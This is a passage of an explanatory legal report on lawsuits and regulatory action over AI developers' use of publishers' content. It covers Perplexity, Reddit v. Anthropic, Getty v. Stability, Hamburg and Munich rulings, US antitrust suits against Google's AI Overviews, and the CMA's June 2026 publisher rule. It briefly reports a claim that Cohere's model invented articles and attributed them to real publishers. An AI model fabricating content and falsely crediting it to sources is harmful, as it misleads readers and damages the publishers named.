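The newspapers lost little by this, because their copyright claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continued. All three parties argued for summary judgment in early September 2026, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The *Times* had asked for the destruction of models that contain its work, and copyright law can support such an order without state law. A company whose data consists of uncopyrighted facts cannot fall back on a copyright claim.

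Claims about false attribution have done better because they rest on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and the Copyright Act preempts only state law. In his April 2025 ruling, Stein let the *Daily News* group proceed with a claim that attributing false information to its newspapers damaged their trademarks. In November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss similar claims by a group of publishers against the AI company Cohere, whose model had invented articles and presented them as the publishers' own.

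Several publishers are trying the same argument against Perplexity. *Perplexity Says ‘Answers Engine’ Doesn’t Trample Trademark, Copyrights* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Perplexity told a New York judge in April that tags naming the source of material do not violate trademark rights. *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs* (Moreno, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* replied that Perplexity cannot blame its users for the output of a system it built. CNN sued on 28 May 2026 over more than 17,000 stories, videos and other items, and *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that it added a trademark claim.

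The trademark claims have the same limit as the Japanese one, since a developer can avoid them by stopping its model from misquoting people. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that a company does not break the Lanham Act merely by omitting the original author's name when it reuses material that copyright no longer protects. A developer whose model learns facts from a newspaper and repeats them accurately without naming the source is therefore probably safe from this kind of claim.

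### Reddit v. Anthropic: a claim without copyright

Reddit cannot use copyright law as the newspapers can. Its users own their posts and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, and only an owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. When Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, it brought only state-law claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its contracts with users, trespass to its servers and unfair competition.

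Reddit licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI under agreements that require them to respect users' deletions. It alleged that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on Reddit posts without such an agreement. It also alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after July 2024, when Anthropic said it had blocked them. Reddit asked for damages and an order forbidding Anthropic to use its data. Anthropic disputed the claims.

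Reddit and Anthropic first disputed which court should hear the case. Anthropic moved it to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, and Reddit asked the court to send it back to state court. Whether the claims are equivalent to copyright claims also affects the merits, because a judge who thinks they are will probably dismiss them as preempted.

The most relevant precedent is unfavourable to Reddit. X, formerly Twitter, sued the data-collection company Bright Data for copying public posts and selling them. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco dismissed the claims. X's users owned their posts, as Reddit's do, and X held only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that letting X forbid copying of those posts by contract would give it a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress designed. X could then stop people from copying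 a post even if its author was happy to let them.

Reddit's claims differ in how much they add to a complaint about copying:

- **Contract.** Reddit says that Anthropic broke a promise, which copyright law does not require. Some American courts accept this as an extra element. The Second Circuit did not accept it in the Genius case, but Reddit sued in California, where that ruling is not binding. Reddit also has to prove that a company agrees to terms of use when its bot visits a page.
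- **Trespass.** California law requires actual damage to the computer system or its working. If Anthropic's bots made 100,000 visits in eleven months, that is about 300 a day, on a site with more than 100 million daily users. Reddit would need evidence of a much heavier load.
- **Unfair competition.** If Reddit only says that Anthropic profited from its posts for free, the claim resembles the one that Tremblay lost. Reddit's strongest addition is that a model trained on posts which users later deleted harms their privacy. Copyright law does not deal with privacy, so this part of the claim has the best chance of surviving.

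In October 2025 Reddit tried another approach in a New York suit against Perplexity and three companies that collect data from search results. It relied mainly on a federal ban on getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and added state claims. Preemption does not apply to the ban because it is federal law. The change may suggest that Reddit doubts state law is enough.

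If Reddit won its contract claim, the ruling could restrict AI training more than any hot-news claim could. Almost every large website has terms of use, and most could forbid training in a single sentence, whether or not they compete with the developer or suffer any harm. Courts have good reason to hesitate before giving websites that power over other people's posts.

### Europe and the UK: a database right that few claimants have used

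The database right looks better suited to these disputes than American law because it does not require fresh information or direct competition. But no EU or UK court is known to have found that training a model infringed it, and the best-known European cases about training data ended without a ruling on the question.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in the English High Court in January 2023. It said that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty pictures. Getty alleged copyright and trademark infringement, and also that Stability had extracted a substantial part of its databases of pictures and captions. Britain kept the database right in its own law after leaving the EU.

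Getty dropped the database claim in June 2025, near the end of the trial. It could not prove that the training took place in the UK, and extraction abroad does not infringe a UK right. Getty also withdrew its copyright claims over training and over the pictures that users generated. By then, Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures.

Justice Joanna Smith ruled on the rest in November 2025. She rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because a model that does not store copies of the pictures is not an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, over early versions of Stable Diffusion that sometimes put a Getty or iStock watermark on the pictures they generated.

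A database maker can avoid the problem of where a model was trained by suing over its answers instead. In a 2012 case about football data, the CJEU ruled that sending database contents to users in a country counts as re-utilisation there if the sender is targeting them, wherever the server is. A company that trained its model in Texas could therefore infringe the database right in Germany if its chatbot is aimed at users there and sends them the database's contents.

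The amount taken then becomes the main difficulty. Suppose a publisher spends heavily on a directory of 100,000 firms and asks a chatbot for the phone number of each one. The chatbot answers correctly for 4,000, or 4 per cent, which is less than half the 10 per cent that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted as substantial in 2010. The developer can also argue that the model learned some of those numbers from the firms' own websites. The publisher would have a stronger claim if the chatbot searched the publisher's directory for each answer, because the answers would cover most of the directory and the publisher's server logs would record the searches.

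The Hamburg litigation over LAION affects anyone who brings a database claim, although it did not include one. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of 5.85 billion links to online pictures, each with a description. Stability AI used the dataset for training. LAION had downloaded the pictures to check whether they matched their descriptions. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, found one of his among them and sued for copyright infringement. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because the law allows data mining for scientific research.

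The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg upheld that result in December 2025 and also applied Article 4, the exception that commercial developers use. The picture came from a photo agency whose terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated copying. The judges held that these terms were not a machine-readable reservation when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

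German law applies the same mining exceptions to the database right. If the ruling stands, a database maker whose only reservation in 2021 was a sentence in its terms of use will probably lose any claim over copies that developers made then. LAION did its copying as a separate step before anyone trained a model, so neither Hamburg court had to decide whether the exception covers everything that happens in training.

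A Munich court addressed part of that question in November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's models could recite song lyrics almost word for word. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover this, since memorising a text is not analysing it. The ruling concerned copyright, but under database law "extraction" includes any transfer to another medium. By the Munich court's reasoning, a model that had memorised a substantial part of a database would infringe the database right, and the database's maker could ask for the model to be deleted. The English court's reasoning suggests that such a model probably would not infringe, but that case concerned a picture generator, and there was no evidence that it had memorised Getty's pictures.

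In March 2025 three organisations of French publishers and authors sued Meta in Paris for training its models on books without permission. They pleaded copyright infringement and *parasitisme*, a French unfair-competition claim against a business that profits from another's work without paying for it, and demanded the removal of the datasets. *Parasitisme* applies even when the two businesses do not compete, which helps book publishers suing the maker of a chatbot. Since 2024, however, France's highest civil court has required claimants to identify the specific economic value that the defendant took, which may be hard for a group that represents thousands of different books.

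The European database right still works best against direct copying by a competitor. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal ruled for the classified-advertising site Leboncoin against a rival that had taken its property listings, and France's highest court upheld the ruling the next year. The facts resembled those in Naver's case against Darwin.

### The tally

The table covers the main private claims over AI training or AI answers brought under unfair-competition law, database law, or closely related state and tort law. It leaves out the copyright and trademark claims that accompany most of them.

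| Country | Suit | Claim | Remedy sought | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | KBS, MBC and SBS v. Naver | Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Damages; ban on training with their articles | Pending; judgment due on 4 February 2027 |
| Japan | Yomiuri v. Perplexity | Tort (lost advertising income) | 2.17 billion yen in all; order to stop copying and delete copies | Pending in May 2026 |
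| Japan | Nikkei and Asahi v. Perplexity | Unfair Competition Prevention Act (false statements) | 2.2 billion yen each; injunction | Pending in May 2026 |
| United States | *The New York Times* and *Daily News* group v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Misappropriation | Damages; injunction | Dismissed in April 2025 |
| United States | Tremblay and others v. OpenAI | California unfair-competition law | Damages; injunction | Dismissed in July 2024 |
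| United States | Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract, trespass, unfair competition and others | Damages; ban on using Reddit data | Pending at the end of 2025 |
| United States | Reddit v. Perplexity and others | State claims alongside a federal one | Damages; injunction | Pending at the end of 2025 |
| France | Publishers' and authors' groups v. Meta | *Parasitisme* | Damages; removal of datasets | Filed in March 2025 |
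| United Kingdom | Getty Images v. Stability AI | Database right | Damages; injunction | Dropped in June 2025 |

The sums claimed are small for companies of this size. The Korean broadcasters' full claim of 47.7 billion won is less than 0.5% of Naver's 2024 revenue. The three Japanese newspapers together want about $45 million from Perplexity, which investors valued at 400 times that amount. A ban on using the material would matter more. If the Seoul court barred Naver from training on the broadcasters' articles, Naver would have to filter them out of every future dataset, and other Korean publishers could ask for the same order.

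## 2025 to 2026: American antitrust suits over Google's AI search answers

The Copyright Act displaces state law but not the federal Sherman Act, so publishers who accuse Google of abusing a monopoly avoid the objection that defeated the misappropriation claims. Judge Mehta's 2024 finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly also made it easier for later claimants to prove its market power. Chegg, a homework-help company, sued Google in Mehta's court in February 2025. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued in September. Two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle of Arkansas and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi, had sued in December 2023. Mehta dismissed all three cases in 2026 at the first stage, when a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

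### What the publishers say Google did

Publishers have long let Google copy their pages for its search index because Google sent them readers. In May 2024 Google began using the same copies to write AI Overviews, which may answer a question fully enough that the reader has no reason to visit the source. Until Google introduced separate controls in 2026, a publisher could keep its work out of these answers only by accepting a less detailed search listing or leaving Google's search results. Other AI developers usually have to negotiate for publishers' work, and News Corp's 2024 licence to OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years.

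Chegg and Penske argued that Google gets such content for free only because it has a monopoly. With real competition, a publisher could favour a search engine that paid to use its content in AI answers or didn't use it there. That is unrealistic at present. After Google, the search engines that sent Emmerich's newspapers the most readers were DuckDuckGo, with 0.17 per cent of the traffic, and Brave, with 0.15 per cent, according to PPC Land. Chegg also warned of harm to the public, predicting a "hollowed-out information ecosystem" in which users never leave Google (Fortune, 2025).

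### How many visits have publishers lost?

Singh cites estimates that AI Overviews reduced visits from Google by around 25 per cent, and by around 50 per cent for certain publishers or kinds of search. The 25 per cent figure comes from a 2025 survey of 19 companies by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association. It overstates the typical loss because it was the top of the range that most members reported. The median fall over eight weeks, compared with a year earlier, was 10 per cent.

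The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and collected about 69,000 Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and in 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. But Google shows summaries more often for long questions than for one-word searches, and people who ask questions may be less likely to click, so some of the gap might exist even without the summaries.

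Ahrefs, a company that sells search-ranking tools, addressed this problem by measuring change over time. It compared 150,000 search terms that had AI Overviews by March 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. The share of searchers who clicked on the top-ranked page fell from 7.3 per cent in March 2024 to 2.6 per cent a year later in the first group, and from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent in the second. If the first group had declined only as fast as the second, its rate would have been about 4 per cent, so the AI answers seem to have reduced clicks on the top page by roughly a third. Ahrefs repeated the comparison with data from December 2025 and estimated a reduction of 58 per cent.

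These results are compatible with the much smaller fall that publishers reported overall. If AI answers appeared on 20 per cent of the searches that led to a publisher and halved the clicks from them, the publisher would lose 10 per cent of its visits from Google. The loss grows as Google shows the answers more often. Google disputes a general decline. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year, but she published no data that could be used to check this.

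The plaintiffs' numbers are harder to interpret. Chegg reported that visits from non-subscribers were 49 per cent lower in January 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2024. The steeper fall fits the spread of AI Overviews, but Chegg was in trouble long before they existed. Its shares, which had once topped $113, lost almost half their value in one day in May 2023 after its chief executive said ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups. They were worth less than $2 when it sued. Students who ask ChatGPT for help with homework would have left Chegg whatever Google did.

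Penske said that AI Overviews appeared on about 20 per cent of the searches that linked to its sites, and that by the end of 2024 its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google began demoting some shopping pages on news sites that year under a policy unrelated to AI, so the fall in income cannot be used to measure how much AI answers cost Penske.

### The legal theories

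Chegg and Penske relied mainly on coercive reciprocal dealing, an uncommon theory in which a powerful company buys from a supplier only if the supplier buys from it. The leading example is a 1965 Supreme Court case about Consolidated Foods, a large grocery business that had bought a maker of dried onion and garlic. Consolidated pressed the food processors that supplied its shops to buy from its new subsidiary. The court thought rival makers might lose customers for reasons unrelated to price or quality.

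Penske Media's theory of reciprocal dealing is that Google supplies search traffic to publishers only if they supply content for AI. Penske divided that content by its use in republishing, training, and grounding answers in current pages. A claimant has to show an agreement, that one side had enough power to coerce the other, and that competition suffered. In its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026), Penske argued that coercive reciprocal dealing should be illegal "per se", or automatically, as price-fixing is. Alternatively, it argued that its claim met the "rule of reason", under which a judge weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

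Tying is a similar theory, but the customer buys both products from the same seller. A claimant must show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power in the one customers need, that customers have no real choice about taking the other, and that the tie substantially affects trade in that other product. Penske alleged that Google had tied AI Overviews to Search.

A monopoly maintenance claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires proof of monopoly power and improper conduct but not of an agreement, because Section 2 applies to companies acting alone. At the hearing in August 2026, Penske's lawyers argued that Google gets for free what OpenAI and Perplexity have to buy, and that this raises rivals' costs and makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

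Every private claimant also needs antitrust standing. Its loss must be of the type the antitrust laws exist to prevent and must normally occur in the market where competition suffered. If Google's conduct kept a rival search engine out, that rival could sue, and so could advertisers who paid more as a result. A newspaper's loss of readers is less directly connected to the harm to competition. Penske said it took part in the search market both as a supplier of content and as a buyer of traffic. It also relied on an exception from a 1982 case, in which a patient alleged that her insurer and psychiatrists had plotted against psychologists. The Supreme Court let her sue because the insurer's refusal to pay her bills was the means of carrying out the alleged plot.

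### Google's replies

Google told the court in May 2025 that Chegg had shown neither standing nor antitrust injury, and called its claims "scattershot" (Vickers and Vasant, 2025, *Google says Chegg's 'scattershot' US antitrust claims over AI should be dismissed*). Against Penske, Google used the argument that eventually succeeded. It said in November 2025 that neither Chegg nor Penske had alleged an agreement with it (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*).

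Google also described AI Overviews as an improvement to its search engine, not a separate product. American judges are reluctant to punish a company for improving its product, even if the improvement destroys another business. A better search engine answers more questions on its own page, so the lost visits might be a result of competition rather than a sign that competition has failed. This is a serious objection to any claim based only on lost traffic, but a weaker one to the claim that Google underpaid for the material it used to make the improvement.

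In January 2026 Google called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. American companies, including monopolists, are generally free to choose their business partners. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped selling a profitable joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against it. A publisher could argue that Google likewise ended a long and profitable arrangement. But Google kept listing the publishers and added a use of their content that they disliked, which fits neither the rule nor the exception well.

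Google's simplest argument was that publishers are free to leave. According to PYMNTS, Google said that they can block indexing entirely and that it guarantees no site any amount of traffic. The freedom to leave is little use to a newspaper that depends on Google for readers, and the point about guarantees turned out to be more important.

### The Helena World Chronicle ruling

Mehta dismissed the newspapers' case on 20 March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* starts with standing. The newspapers had described themselves as suppliers to the search market. Mehta accepted that suppliers can sue when buyers form a cartel to push prices down, but held that they normally cannot sue over reduced competition in the market they supply. The newspapers had lost profits and licence fees as news publishers, but the harm to competition they described was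 among search engines.

The publishers had also called themselves buyers of search traffic. Mehta replied that traffic could not be both what they bought and the payment they received for their content. He found no written or oral agreement. In his account, Google copies the web for free, and publishers leave their pages open hoping to attract visitors.

The newspapers then claimed that Google was monopolizing online news itself, with 66 per cent of the market. They reached this figure by counting all 767.8 billion visits to Google, YouTube and Gemini over a year as visits to a news publisher, including those by people who typed "Amazon" into Google to go shopping or watched old music videos. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The newspapers had also conceded that it was fairly easy to start an online news business.

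On tying, Mehta pointed out that the newspapers did not buy anything extra from Google. If anything, Google was the buyer, because it received the articles. He also agreed with Google that AI Overviews was part of Search. The legal test is whether enough people want the two things separately for it to be efficient to sell them that way, and he found it hard to imagine separate demand for one kind of search result. Perplexity's business suggests that many people do want AI answers with links from another company, though Perplexity offers a whole search service, not a summary to place above Google's results. In a footnote, Mehta allowed that Gemini, which people use as a chatbot outside Search, "may very well be a separate product". That would not have helped the newspapers, because they do not buy Gemini either.

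In another footnote, on the purpose of antitrust law, Mehta observed that Bing and DuckDuckGo could still collect the same articles for their own AI products, so Google's practice did not appear to deprive its rivals of anything. The newspapers had not argued otherwise, but Penske later did, by comparing what Google pays with what its rivals pay.

The newspapers had asked for an opt-out from AI Overviews that would not affect their ranking, and a rule requiring Google to get consent before training on their work. The ruling gave them neither. A co-owner of the Helena paper said the group might appeal, according to the Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now*.

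### "An expectation is not an agreement"

After this defeat, Chegg and Penske quickly asked for a hearing, saying that their claims differed from Helena's "in outcome-determinative ways", as MLex (2026) reported in May. They had some reason for confidence. When Mehta rejected the newspapers' tying claim, he wrote that their complaint really described a sale conditioned on reciprocal supply, and Chegg and Penske had pleaded reciprocal dealing.

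At the August hearing in Penske's case, Mehta reportedly said that the situation "all seems really unfair", that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers", and that improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". He also reportedly said that a market was forming in which AI companies pay for content. Search Engine Journal took these remarks from posts by Jason Kint, who attended the hearing and runs Digital Content Next, so one side selected them. Even so, they made a dismissal look less likely.

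On 30 September Mehta dismissed both cases. The plaintiffs had alleged only that they expected traffic if they made their content available for free. Mehta replied that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*), and without an agreement there was no reciprocal dealing. In his view, the publishers had merely described how a search engine normally operates.

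The tying claims failed for related reasons. Mehta held that Google does not make any particular amount of traffic conditional on content, since a site that lets Google crawl it may receive a great deal of traffic or none. He again treated AI Overviews as part of Search. *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) reports that an attempted-monopolization claim concerning another market failed because the complaint defined that market too vaguely, and that Mehta did not consider the state-law claims. Penske could in principle take its unjust-enrichment claim to state court, but it would face the preemption problem it had avoided by suing under antitrust law.

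Mehta's finding that there was no agreement is open to criticism. The newspapers had quoted a senior Google News manager who spoke of "a balance" between what Google gains from indexing and the traffic it gives publishers. Many commercial relationships rest on practice rather than a signed contract, and publishers who adjust their sites to Google's instructions are doing more than hoping for traffic. In Mehta's favor, Google indexes millions of sites whose owners have never thought about it, and sends many of them almost no visitors, so it would be odd to say that each owner had agreed to a trade. An appeals court could side with the publishers on this point and still dismiss the cases for lack of standing.

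### Unfairness without a remedy

Judge Mehta had some sympathy for the publishers, but they could not win just by showing that Google's terms were unfair. They had to show either an agreement that restrained trade or conduct that shut out a competitor, and also that they themselves had suffered a loss in the relevant market.

A reciprocal dealing claim requires an agreement, so Google was in a stronger position in court because it had promised publishers nothing, although they got less from it. If Google had offered each publisher a contract promising 10,000 visits a month in return for the right to use the publisher's articles in AI answers, a publisher that signed because it depended on Google would have had a much better claim. The French authority did not need to show an agreement when it ordered Google to negotiate in 2020, because French publishers had a legal right over extracts and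 European law treats unfair terms as a possible abuse of dominance.

Singh thinks American law could still apply to Google's conduct if the government treated the company as a monopsonist, a buyer with enough power to set the price. On this view, Google acquires content for two separate purposes, search indexing and AI, and publishers who want to supply the first must also supply the second. This avoids the objection that publishers don't buy anything. It would also put publishers in the market where the harm occurs, much like the suppliers who, as Mehta accepted, can sue a buyers' cartel. The government doesn't need antitrust standing anyway.

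But the government would have to persuade a judge that Google "buys" pages it copies for free, and that it has market power as a buyer of content for AI. OpenAI and other companies also buy that content, so Google's dominance in search may not be enough to prove dominance in that market. However, only Google can get so much of the content for free, which is evidence in the government's favour.

There is no public sign that Chegg or Penske has appealed. The government's search case against Google has reached the federal appeals court in Washington, where both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the appeals court rejected the finding that Google illegally maintained its monopoly, publishers would lose the ruling on which Chegg and Penske built their cases. Although no American court ordered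 it to, Google is running a pilot that pays roughly 100 publishers for contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, according to reporting cited in PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026).

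## December 2025 to late 2026: regulators examine publishers' content in AI search

Authorities in the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea can all act against unfair terms, and each has received complaints or opened inquiries about the use of publishers' work in AI products. By early December 2026, only Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was known to have ordered a change.

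### The Commission's case against Google

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened case AT.40983 to investigate whether Google had abused its dominance by using other people's content for AI. Publishers had been asking for such a case for months. In July 2025 three groups, including the British legal campaign Foxglove, complained to the Commission about AI Overviews and asked the CMA for an interim measure (Foo, 2025, *Exclusive-Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers*).

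Part of the case is about exploitation, meaning unfair terms that Google may have imposed on publishers whose pages it uses for AI search answers. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) reports that the Commission has a similar concern about YouTube. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include training generative AI models, and Google does not pay for this use.

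To show that such terms are unfair, the Commission can rely on a 1974 case about a Belgian collecting society. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a dominant organisation abuses its position if it imposes obligations that its purpose does not require and that unfairly restrict the other side's freedom. Google has to copy a newspaper's pages to list them in search results, but it does not obviously need permission to write its own answers from them. Google can reply that these answers are now part of Search, an argument that Judge Mehta accepted in the United States. But since June 2026 Google has let publishers opt out of AI answers without affecting their ordinary listing, which makes it harder to argue that Search could not have worked this way before.

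The rest of the case is about whether Google is shutting out rival AI developers. YouTube's policies forbid other developers to train models on its videos, while Google trains its own models on them. Google also gets publishers' pages for AI answers through its search crawler, while its rivals often have to buy licences. The Commission would have to show that these advantages can keep competitors out. That will be difficult for language models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have built some of the strongest ones without permission to train on YouTube. It may be easier for models that generate video, and for search answers, which need a constant supply of fresh pages.

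The two parts of the case could also lead to conflicting remedies. The Commission could help rivals by making YouTube let every developer train on its videos, but creators would then have even less control over their work. Requiring Google to ask creators' permission and pay them would benefit creators and remove Google's cost advantage, but rivals would still need YouTube's consent to use the videos.

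In February 2026 the European Publishers Council, which represents large media companies, added its own complaint. It argued that Google is an unavoidable trading partner and that its conduct prevents a market from developing in which AI companies pay for journalism. It also said that Google systematically breaks EU copyright law, including the press publishers' right on which the French case relied, and that this is a sign of exploitative abuse. This last argument resembles the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on Facebook, which let a competition authority take a breach of data-protection law into account. The Commission would take a risk by depending on the argument, because no court has settled how the publishers' right applies to AI answers. Google called the complaint inaccurate and an attempt to hold back useful features, according to Business Recorder's *Google hit by European publishers’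 complaint to EU over AI Overviews*.

### What Britain ordered in June 2026

A 2024 law lets the CMA write rules for any company it has designated as having "strategic market status", without having to prove an abuse. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026, and imposed it on 3 June. The final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives three reasons for the rule: publishers had too little choice over how Google's AI used their content, too little information about that use, and poor attribution when their work appeared in answers.

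Google must let publishers withhold content that it collects through its search crawler from both training and grounding. The controls work as follows:

| Use of a publisher's pages | How the publisher refuses | Google's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode | A new search control for whole directories of a site | 3 December 2026 |
| The same use, page by page | A finer version of that control | 3 March 2027 |
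| Training and fine-tuning the models behind those features | Google-Extended, the existing instruction in robots.txt | 3 December 2026 |
| Training and grounding Gemini and other AI products outside Search | Google-Extended | 3 December 2026 |

The nine-month period therefore applies only to the page-level control. Google had argued that it would need to crawl sites more often to offer this control, and then told the CMA it could have it ready in nine months. The CMA insisted on page-level control because many sites publish different kinds of material. A newspaper, for example, might want to keep an investigation out of AI answers but let them use its cinema listings.

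Fine-tuning was the most disputed point. The CMA's January proposal covered grounding in Search but not the training of the models used there. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune the models on their articles and then no longer need to look them up. Google replied that fine-tuning does not take readers away from publishers, and that excluding articles from it might worsen its ranking of search results. The CMA sided with the publishers. Google later said it did not expect to need an additional control to comply, so the burden was probably smaller than its first response suggested.

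The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* state that Google need not remove content already added to its models. Google had told the CMA that removal was not feasible, as it had told the French authority about PaLM 2. A newspaper that opts out in December 2026 therefore keeps its future articles out of training, but its older articles still contribute to existing models.

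Google also may not get around a refusal by, for example, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But it may use open-source datasets that contain the same pages, provided the datasets' makers obtained them legally. Publishers called this a loophole, because the legality of many such datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that anyone can use the datasets. A publisher that wants to stay out of Google's training data would therefore also have to block the crawlers of dataset makers such as Common Crawl.

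Publishers asked to control more uses of their content separately, and the CMA refused most of these requests. A publisher cannot appear in AI Overviews and stay out of AI Mode. It also cannot let Gemini look up its articles while refusing to let Google train on them, because Google-Extended covers both. Google argued that a publisher with that choice would get free traffic from a product it had not helped to build. The CMA refused on narrower grounds, saying it had seen no evidence that further separation was needed to address its concerns about Google's power in search.

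The rule applies to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is. A newspaper in Lyon can use it to keep its articles out of answers shown in Manchester, but not in Paris. Training is harder to divide by country, because people in many countries use the same model, and Google-Extended already works worldwide. In practice, the part of the rule on training affects the data Google uses to train its general models, although it does not limit their size or capability.

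### Attribution, information and the crawler dispute

When an AI answer in Search uses a publisher's content, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately, and must give readers a clear way to reach the original. The CMA's January draft would have required "sufficient" attribution and a link to sources that had made a "significant contribution". The CMA dropped both phrases after Google said it could not tell which sources had contributed significantly and might have to list dozens.

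It also dropped a plan to make Google publish accuracy figures for its answers. Only Google would have had to publish them, so readers could not have compared it with other services. Google must still explain how it measures accuracy and corrects mistakes.

Google must tell each publisher how often AI search features displayed its content, how many readers clicked through, and which visits to its site came from those features. This helps publishers, who have had to rely on surveys and outside estimates to judge the effect of AI answers. However, the data will be less useful because Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

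Most publishers who responded to the CMA wanted a stronger measure, a separate crawler for AI. Google now uses one crawler for both ordinary search and the AI features within it. Separate crawlers would let a publisher block the AI crawler on its own server and check its logs for compliance, whereas an opt-out requires the publisher to trust Google's internal systems.

The CMA thought both measures could be equally effective, since a company with two crawlers could still move pages between its own systems, and someone would still have to check for this. It rejected requiring separate crawlers because of the cost. Google's main crawler accounts for about half of all web crawling by the estimate the CMA used, and running another on that scale would also burden the sites. Publishers pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft already use separate crawlers, but Microsoft told the CMA that requiring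 separation would be disproportionate.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* bars Google from punishing a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking it lower, and requires Google to let the publisher keep its ordinary extracts. The CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. The CMA's separate *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within AI features.

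The rule does not require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers wanted Google to have to get their consent in advance, and others wanted compulsory licensing, which the CMA left to the government's separate work on AI and copyright. The CMA promised to monitor what publishers earn and, if necessary, to bring forward further measures for "a fair exchange of value". The rule expires in October 2030 unless the CMA renews Google's designation.

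### Brussels asks about the same opt-out

Google announced its new search control on the day the CMA issued the order, and said it would offer the control worldwide. The Commission then had to decide whether a remedy designed for Britain would also resolve its own case. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire with a deadline of 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), which made the questionnaire public on 1 September, reports that the Commission asked whether publishers would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. The Commission also asked about changes Google announced in May, when it began to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI search.

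That merger means publishers lose more by opting out. When an AI answer was an occasional box above the links, a publisher that withdrew from it lost one place on the page. If most people start reading the AI answer first, a publisher that withdraws will be missing from the part of the page that matters most. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a choice between two unattractive options.

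On 29 October, three months after AI Overviews reached France, five French publishers' organisations announced a complaint to the Commission. They were the CPA, GESTE and SPIIL, which had criticised the launch in July; the magazine publishers' union SEPM, which represents 80 companies; and FNPS, the federation of the specialist press. Publishers already had the opt-out, but the organisations say that Google gives them no "effective control" over the use of their content.

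The five French publisher groups have not published their complaint, so their evidence is hard to assess. Their public statement contains no traffic figures and no list of affected sites (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The groups say they are giving the Commission documents collected in France since July. If those documents show how many publishers tried the opt-out and what happened to their traffic, they would be more useful than the earlier complaints, which predate the opt-out.

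The French complaint is the latest known step in the case. The Commission had not publicly charged Google by early December 2026, a year after opening the investigation. It could still do so and, if it finds an abuse, fine Google up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It could also accept binding promises from Google without finding an abuse, as the French authority did in 2022. An opt-out might be enough to settle the publishers' complaint this way, but it would not help YouTube creators or rival developers, or compensate publishers for the time before it was available.

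### Is the opt-out a real choice?

The opt-out from AI answers is a weak option for most publishers that depend on search, because Google can still write the answer from other sites.

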